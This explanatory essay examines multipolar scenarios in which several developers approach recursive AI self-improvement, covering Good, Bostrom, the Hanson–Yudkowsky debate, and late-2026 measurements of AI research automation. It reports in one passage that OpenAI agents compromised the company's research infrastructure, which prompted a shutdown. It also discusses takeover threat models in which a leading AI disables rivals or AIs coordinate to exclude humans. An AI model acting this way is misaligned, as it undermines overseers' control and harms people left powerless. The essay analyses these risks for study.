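# Multipolar AI scenarios in which several actors approach recursive self-improvement together

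## What it means for several actors to near self-improving AI at once

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. In a multipolar scenario, several actors have comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. These actors may be companies, states, or AI systems that pursue their own strategies. In a unipolar scenario, by contrast, one actor is far enough ahead to prevail over everyone else. When RSI approaches in a multipolar world, several developers come close to it within months of each other, and each has to decide how fast to go while watching the others.

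Much of the early writing on recursive self-improvement (RSI) dealt with a single project that gains a large lead over everyone else. Having several close competitors raises other worries. A company that would like to slow down for safety may expect a rival to overtake it, and a government that sees another country near the threshold may consider sabotage. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that several leading actors are safer than one. Writers use the same terms for quite different situations, so these claims are hard to judge until the terms are defined.

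### From Good's argument to a closed loop

The idea of an AI that builds its own successors goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The writer Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complained that Good had not followed the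 thought through, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good's passage describes a single machine, with no competitor a few months behind. The machine also starts out better than everyone at everything, whereas AI can take over research from people one piece at a time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it.

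At the modest end of that range, AI helps human researchers. Ord's examples include an AI system that designed a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices (the basic operation in a neural network) and systems that help write the code for new AI. People still choose the questions and judge the answers, and the research would stop without them.

Further along, AI does most of the research while people set the direction and approve the important steps. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the point past which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement the "crossover". Human labour still limits the pace at this stage. If people do a tenth of the work at their old speed and everything else has to wait for them, progress can be at most ten times as fast as before, however fast the AI is.

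In a closed loop of AI self-improvement, no step needs a person, so human work no longer limits the pace of research. The research also continues until someone decides to stop it, whereas before it needed people to keep it going. A closed loop is probably easier to keep secret too, since fewer people need to know about it.

The share of research done by AI doesn't by itself determine how fast capabilities improve. Ord counts a process as RSI even if it only multiplies the speed of progress by a constant, or if the gains soon fade. An intelligence explosion is narrower: a period in which RSI makes capabilities grow much faster than they did under human-led research. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI does most of its research without being close to an intelligence explosion.

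Ord gives several reasons to think RSI is dangerous. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or public deliberation. A single AI with bad aims could corrupt every system it helps to build. Larger jumps in capability between releases would give society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do. Another danger arises only when there are several actors. RSI would widen the gap in capability between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all contest more likely.

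### How a lead could turn into lasting control

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans. Bostrom called it fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The length of a takeoff affects who can influence it. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a slow takeoff as one in which ordinary political and economic competition among many parties decides the outcome, with plenty of chances to intervene and nobody in overall control. A fast takeoff gives little warning, so whoever builds the AI must have the safety work ready beforehand.

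A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports his estimate that leading technological projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A six-month lead matters little if takeoff lasts thirty years, but if takeoff lasts six weeks, the leader finishes before the follower begins. Bostrom thought that even a follower that had already begun might be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Whether a lead widens like this depends on both arithmetic and how easily ideas spread.

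A big enough gap would give the leader what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by one's opponents. By this definition, a state with by far the best AI would not have a decisive strategic advantage if a rival could still land nuclear missiles on its cities.

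Commenters under Grace's summary applied the concept to the period just after 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs. One thought that a US government without scruples could have used them to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle this counterfactual, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring domination from even a spectacular technical lead.

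It also matters how quickly the leader can act. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two AI agents, where the first prepares an attack that would permanently disempower the second, and the second prepares a defence. The first AI ends up alone if

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. Suppose the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3. Then a single winner is nearly certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence, its probability falls to about 0.3%. (These are illustrations, not estimates.) The length of the takeoff drops out of the formula, since both AIs have to go through it. This looks like a contradiction of Bostrom, for whom a faster takeoff makes one winner more likely. But the formula treats attack time as given, and a leader that has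 just come through a very fast takeoff faces a much weaker opponent, so it would presumably need less time to prepare.

A winner might set up a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that enough people follow and enforce. Bostrom saw an advantage in all of these, since they can solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that defeat a world of independent powers. The drawback is that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation, with no neighbour left to overtake it or take in its refugees. He thought it more likely than not that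 life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

For a lead to produce a singleton, the front-runner would have to improve itself more efficiently than others can, reach superintelligence while they are still behind, gain a decisive strategic advantage, and use it to disable competing projects. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) objects that none of these steps is certain, and the last one involves a choice. Bostrom thought a superintelligence more likely than a human group to take that last step, partly because it might be less risk-averse. Another of Grace's commenters pointed out that a government offered even odds of hegemony and destruction would probably decline, while an AI that is not risk-averse might accept. Human restraint cannot be counted on either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in which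 the first actor to build superintelligence forcibly stops all other AI programmes and so makes its position permanent, though it is unclear whether a state that won this way could remain internally stable.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and whether one project would pull away

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length over whether any single project could get that far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts. "Foom" was their word for a rapid, local intelligence explosion. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a definition in which Yudkowsky expected the increase to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and to end in a system that could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades to develop.

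Yudkowsky argued that science speeds up because each discovery makes others easier, but the human brain that makes the discoveries has hardly changed since the invention of agriculture. An AI that can redesign itself would not have this limit. A weak AI would achieve little by trying, as would a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. Above some threshold, however, each improvement would speed up the next, and the AI would advance rapidly towards the limits of its hardware. Yudkowsky denied that diminishing returns would set in around the human level. Human brains are vastly more capable than chimpanzee brains, despite having only about four times the volume and a similar design, so better design seems to bring large gains in that range.

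Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It sells almost nothing, uses each generation of tools to build the next, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built the computer mouse, a working hypertext system and early video conferencing, with the aim of using better tools to make better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson did not think the team lacked a few key insights. He thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users that one team cannot replace. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools did not improve the team's brains.

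For a world of several close developers, the most useful part of the debate may be Hanson's list of factors that determine how far ahead the best competitor finishes. The lead tends to be larger if past wins help a competitor win again, if the first to arrive can easily grab and defend a resource, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to be smaller if competitors buy inputs from each other, share standards, or leak information. With more competitors, the best finishes closer to the second best but further ahead of the average. Yudkowsky agreed with all of these factors and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Hanson was not sure he understood the addition, and did not see why AIs should accumulate advantages faster than human teams with good tools.

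Much of the disagreement is about how much an AI's research contributes to its own next round of research, compared with what its developer buys from the rest of the world or leaks to others. Neither man could measure these effects in 2008.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a position close to Hanson's in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually diffuse and that a small group with an advantage does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world. By the same arithmetic, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a 100-fold jump. Christiano also allowed that in wartime, when sharing a technology can empower an enemy, coalitions might form until at most a handful of factions remained. That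 outcome is nearer to the multipolar case than either Yudkowsky's lone project or Hanson's worldwide community.

The two scenarios can also follow one another. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how power might concentrate during a takeoff, points out that a company may keep its algorithms secret but still profit most by renting out its AI. Richer or slower rivals can then use that AI to build their own, which favours a multipolar outcome. But the leader might at some point stop maximising its income and use all of its AI's output for self-improvement. Its rivals would then lose access just as the leader speeds up.

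Rivals might also notice a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky held that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI were visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Secrecy would be harder if several competitors were near the same threshold and knew what to look for.

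### What "multipolar" counts

A "multipolar" AI world can mean one with several developers, several independent AI agents, or several powers remaining at the end. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AI agents. Their "polarity problem" is how likely it is that one superintelligence, rather than many, will shape the future. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* uses the word for an outcome in which treaties or other outside factors hold the agents back before any of them gains a decisive strategic advantage. The competitors in an "AI race" are usually companies or countries. A world that is multipolar in one of these senses is often multipolar in the others, but it need not be.

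A race among many developers can still end with one winner. Suppose four companies are within three months of each other when one of them achieves recursive self-improvement, withdraws its best model from customers and pulls ahead of the rest. Until then, the world was multipolar. *Paths to singleton* argues that a multipolar situation can turn into a singleton, but that a singleton, once established, has both the motive and the means to suppress challengers.

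One developer can also supply many agents. Grace describes a company that sells a range of organisations versions of its AI, each modified for the buyer's goals. In some sense that company's AI has taken over the world, but the copies act for much of society, and the company may have no more power over events than its customers do. For the same reason, AI that can outwork all of humanity does not by itself give anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

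Many AIs can also act together as a single power. Yudkowsky feared an intelligence explosion even if it was spread across many AIs, because he expected them to easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal system. Hanson expected the AIs to leave human law alone, for fear of undermining the legal protections they relied on themselves. If Yudkowsky was right, the number of AI systems or of their makers would be a poor guide to whether humans still had any influence.

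The number of independent agents also matters for alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a ten percent chance of being aligned. If there is only one superintelligence, humanity has a one in ten chance that it is aligned. In a large population, about ten percent of the systems would be aligned and might act as humanity's advocates, which is one of the reasons they tentatively prefer a multipolar world. This reasoning assumes that the chances are independent, however. A thousand copies of one model count as only one attempt at alignment, and four companies that use the same training methods may have made fewer than four independent attempts.

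The table compares one leader far ahead with several developers close together. Its entries are questions because the answers are in dispute.

| | One actor far ahead | Several actors close together |
|---|---|---|
| Who can slow down alone? | Is the lead long enough for the leader to pause and still be first, and would it choose to? | Does a pause by one developer slow the field, or only change who leads it? |
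| What do rivals fear? | Do they fear the leader's future dominance enough to attack or sabotage it while they still can? | Does each fear that another will break away, and does that fear push all of them to hurry? |
| How many alignment attempts are made? | Does everything depend on one attempt, and does the lead leave time to get it right? | Are the attempts independent, or do the developers share the same methods and the same mistakes? |
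| How is power distributed? | What, if anything, could restrain the winner? | Does the balance last, or does it end in one winner, or in AI systems that act together? |

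## How close the leading developers stood to self-improvement, and to each other, in late 2026

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had no way to measure how much an AI contributes to its own next round of research. By the second half of 2026 the leading companies were publishing figures on this, and outsiders had started to check them. Rankings of released models also indicate roughly how many months separate the developers. Both measures are patchy, largely because the companies do not release their strongest models or their most informative evidence.

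### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the most detailed account in *When AI builds itself*. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because the measure counts lines and ignores quality.

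Code is probably the easiest part of AI research to hand over to AI. Whether the rest can be handed over depends a lot on who sets the goal. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

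In a harder test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

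Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful direction, then showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments where the human had erred, the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, if one trusts a Claude model to be the judge.

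In September Anthropic proposed a more direct measure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of AI research and development AI performs itself, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

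OpenAI uses other measures. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. These figures measure use, and an agent may get much more or much less done in eight hours than a person does.

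People at OpenAI were still steering its agents a good deal. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI's target date for a full automated AI researcher, rather than an intern-level one, is March 2028.

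How much research a company can hand to its agents also depends on whether it can control them. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which training ran. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on its new Astra model because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. The chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto much of the freed capacity, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total amount of training hardly changed.

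### Whether research has sped up

OpenAI warned that the remaining human work and the supply of compute can still limit the pace of research, however much its agents do. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown a lot since 2025, so either the agents or the added compute could be the cause.

The best outside evidence on pace is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between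 March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

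METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Engineers are each producing eight times as much code while the pace of progress has perhaps doubled, which is roughly what one would expect if much of the process still has to wait for people. The speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers. According to Globaia's summary, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

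Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's, but the company presented them more cautiously in public. Its public report in August said AI had sped up research greatly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, which METR read, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true value could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

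Staff estimates deserve less weight than any of the evidence above. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company expected the real effect to be somewhat smaller. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report to support a conclusion about the danger from automated research. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and its own previous research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much research could speed up before AI automated all of it.

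The doubling at Anthropic may have a quite different explanation. Writing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that doubling. Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024 but did in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off gain from the same technique a year later. If AI were compounding its own progress, one might expect a company to speed up more than once, but in these data each company has done so only once.

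METR accepted that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so the disagreement is about what has kept the pace up since then. A few more quarters of data would help distinguish a one-off gain, which would produce a straight line at the new slope, from compounding, which would produce a line that keeps bending upwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, favours the compounding explanation. He stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the line will keep bending upwards, and the only evidence for this so far is one change of slope.

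Google DeepMind was more sceptical that its AI was improving itself. In *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, the news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

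These statements can both be true. Kavukcuoglu was using self-improvement in a broad sense, like Ord's, and AI can contribute a great deal to each new model while the overall rate of progress stays the same, for example if new ideas are getting harder to find and AI makes up the difference. The October finding does rule out the visible start of an intelligence explosion at Google DeepMind, at least on the company's own index.

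The percentages from the three companies are hard to compare. Anthropic's 80% measures who typed the code, its 26% measures who led the task, and Google DeepMind's 88% measures how often a person had to get involved, so a single company could report all three numbers at once.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a network learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so better predictions mean lower loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

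OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the compute and data used to train it, would suggest a slowdown.

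Loss is useful as a measure because it doesn't saturate the way a test with a maximum score does, and nobody has to write new questions as the models improve. But a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss doesn't mean that research is going seven times faster, or that the models are improving seven times as fast at useful tasks. The ratio can also be large just because progress in the earlier period was very slow.

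OpenAI may have had an unusually poor earlier period. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the break in the METR chart falls at about the same time. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human ideas together, and then used the compute it had built up in the meantime. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, without insisting that it is what happened, and thinks METR should have included it. It seems a reasonable default because it relies only on what was already public about OpenAI's difficulties. If it is right, the steep fall should end once the backlog of ideas is used up.

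The loss figures leave out reinforcement learning altogether. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't depend on the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. (Both companies were discussing loss as a possible basis for limits on the speed of development.)

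General capability indices have not broken their trend the way OpenAI's loss has. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in early December that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs before they answer. A model could then be much better at prediction without a matching rise in its benchmark scores. METR offered this as a hypothesis, in a note it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until someone tests it, the loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026 but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

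### How many months separate the developers

Analysts usually measure a lead in months by taking a follower's score on a benchmark or index and finding when the leader first reached it. The result depends on which test they use, and also on release dates, because outsiders can only test what a company has released.

The gap between the top three American companies' released models is too small to mean much. In late October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index. In November it put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The order changes within weeks, and the company with the latest release tends to lead. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, also puts Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI tried six models, including these two, on real tasks from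 its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

The order has changed over longer periods too. nostalgebraist reads the ECI data as showing that OpenAI's jump in 2024 let it overtake the other developers and dominate the frontier for a while, and that Anthropic then caught up because it was improving faster after its own jump. If this is right, OpenAI's lead of some months at the end of 2024 had disappeared by late 2026, and Anthropic did not need a closed loop of self-improvement to catch up.

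The gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download, is wider but still short. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, estimated it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Based on Artificial Analysis's general benchmark scores, he calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had estimated in October that the gap was six to seven months. There is no comparable figure for research automation.

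Raschka's three-month figure is also a rough estimate of the American lead over China, since the best closed models are American and the best open one is Chinese. Other comparisons make the lead look smaller. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the yearly AI Index, reports that American and Chinese models traded first place several times after early 2025, and that the top American model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. That difference in score is hard to convert into months. The institute also warned that a high Arena leaderboard rank may partly reflect adaptation to the platform, and that up to 42% of the questions in one widely used test were invalid.

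Distillation is another reason to be careful with the short Chinese lag. A follower can train its model on the outputs of a leader's model and reach a similar score, even if it couldn't have got there first. We therefore can't tell from scores whether a developer could keep up the same pace without a leader to follow. This matters more for RSI than for ordinary products, because a leader that stops releasing its best models also stops supplying outputs to copy.

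### What Chinese developers have, and what they say they are building

The difference in computing power is much larger than the difference in scores. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

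This compares two buildings, so it doesn't mean that China has 7% of America's compute. A country can spread its chips over many sites, and Chinese companies have also been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Their access to those rented chips was in doubt by late 2026, because an American rule that took effect in November requires licences for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Domestic chips could replace some of the lost computing power. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, said in December that Huawei chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, though serving users is easier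 than training a frontier model.

Compute matters particularly for self-improvement because automated researchers need it both to operate and to run the experiments they propose. A developer with few chips could have an AI as good at research as its rivals' and still get less research out of it.

Chinese developers are also pursuing self-improving AI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports a speech by Luo Fuli, who leads development of the electronics company Xiaomi's MiMo model, at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026. She predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year, and told an audience of policymakers and investors that her field had begun to see "an implementable and actionable path" to it. This was a forecast, and she gave no figures to compare with the American ones on how much research AI was doing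 or how much the pace of research had changed.

### Who was near, and what outsiders could not see

By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI could fairly be called near to recursive self-improvement, in the sense that their AI did a large part of the research work and, at least at Anthropic, had probably made progress noticeably faster. But people at both companies still chose the problems, judged the results, and had to intervene in much of the work in between. Whether "near" means one year or five depends on how soon AI can take over those parts, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

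Google DeepMind belongs with them because of its models. The case is weaker on automation, since the company's own October figures showed no acceleration, but a company that is level with the leaders and already has AI writing most of its code cannot be far behind on automation. Moonshot and DeepSeek release models near the frontier, but nobody has shown that either company is near self-improvement, and their shortage of chips is a good reason to doubt it. Amazon is further back by Raschka's measure. SpaceX has the largest data centre in Epoch AI's comparison and could quickly become a serious contender if its research matched its hardware.

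All of these judgements rest on released models and on what companies choose to publish, which may lag well behind what they have. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. In TIME, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presented an October report on the companies' efforts to build self-improving AI as a rare look inside.

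Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced research abilities for internal use. The count is lower in the detailed results, where half of the 20 who answered clearly expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release.

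The sample is small and far from random. Invitations went to 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The reasons people gave are more useful. In twelve interviews they mentioned that releasing such a model would help competitors, and in ten that a company with limited compute would gain more from using it for research than from selling access. In ten interviews, people raised the need for revenue as a reason to release. One startup founder said that the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that it is hard to impress investors with a product nobody can buy.

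Hidden models distort any estimate of a lead that relies on release dates. Suppose two developers each wait some time between finishing a model and releasing it. Then

observed lead = true lead + follower's delay − leader's delay.

If the leader holds its models back for four months and the follower for only one, an observed lead of three months corresponds to a true lead of six. If the follower holds its models back longer, an observed lead of three months could be no lead at all. These delays are invented for illustration, since companies don't publish the real ones. The distortion would be greatest when it matters most, because a developer whose AI had begun to speed up its research sharply would have the strongest reason to keep that AI for itself.

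Outside inspection helps only in part. METR got far more access than any rival or government is known to have had, but it still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This was sensible for a company in a close race, and perhaps even responsible, but it left OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese government with METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving, which ranges from 1.3 to 3, and little of the evidence they would need to narrow it.

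## How a small lead grows or shrinks when AI builds AI

Suppose two developers follow the same path and one of them stays exactly a month behind. How much better the leader's AI is depends on how fast both are moving. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is about 6% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is twice as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 20 times. In general,

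leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time),

so a shorter doubling time widens the gap even though neither developer has gained a day on the other.

With steady doubling, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant. Under hyperbolic growth, the ratio rises because each doubling takes less time than the one before, and capability approaches infinity at a fixed date *T*. The simplest case is C(t) = 1/(T − t). If the follower reaches each level *L* later than the leader, the ratio is 1 + L/(T − t). With a one-month lag, the leader is 8% ahead a year before *T*, twice as capable a month before, and about 31 times as capable a day before. Nobody expects infinite capability, but a real process could follow such a curve for a while before something stops it.

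*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a belief among supporters of the dominance doctrine that once AI does the research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. But if both actors follow the same growth curve, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's increases only if growth is faster than exponential. Even then, if the lead is one month, the follower still reaches every level the leader does, a month later, so the lead is insurmountable only if the leader uses that month to stop the follower.

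The meaning of "twice as capable" also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Measuring a lead in months avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how much advantage the lead gives.

### What it takes for growth to run away

Ord's paper is about when RSI would produce growth of this explosive kind. Let *A* be some measure of AI capability. The usual model makes its rate of growth proportional to a power of its current level:

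dA/dt = kA^r.

If r = 1, growth is exponential. If r is smaller, growth is slower than exponential, and if r is larger, growth is hyperbolic.

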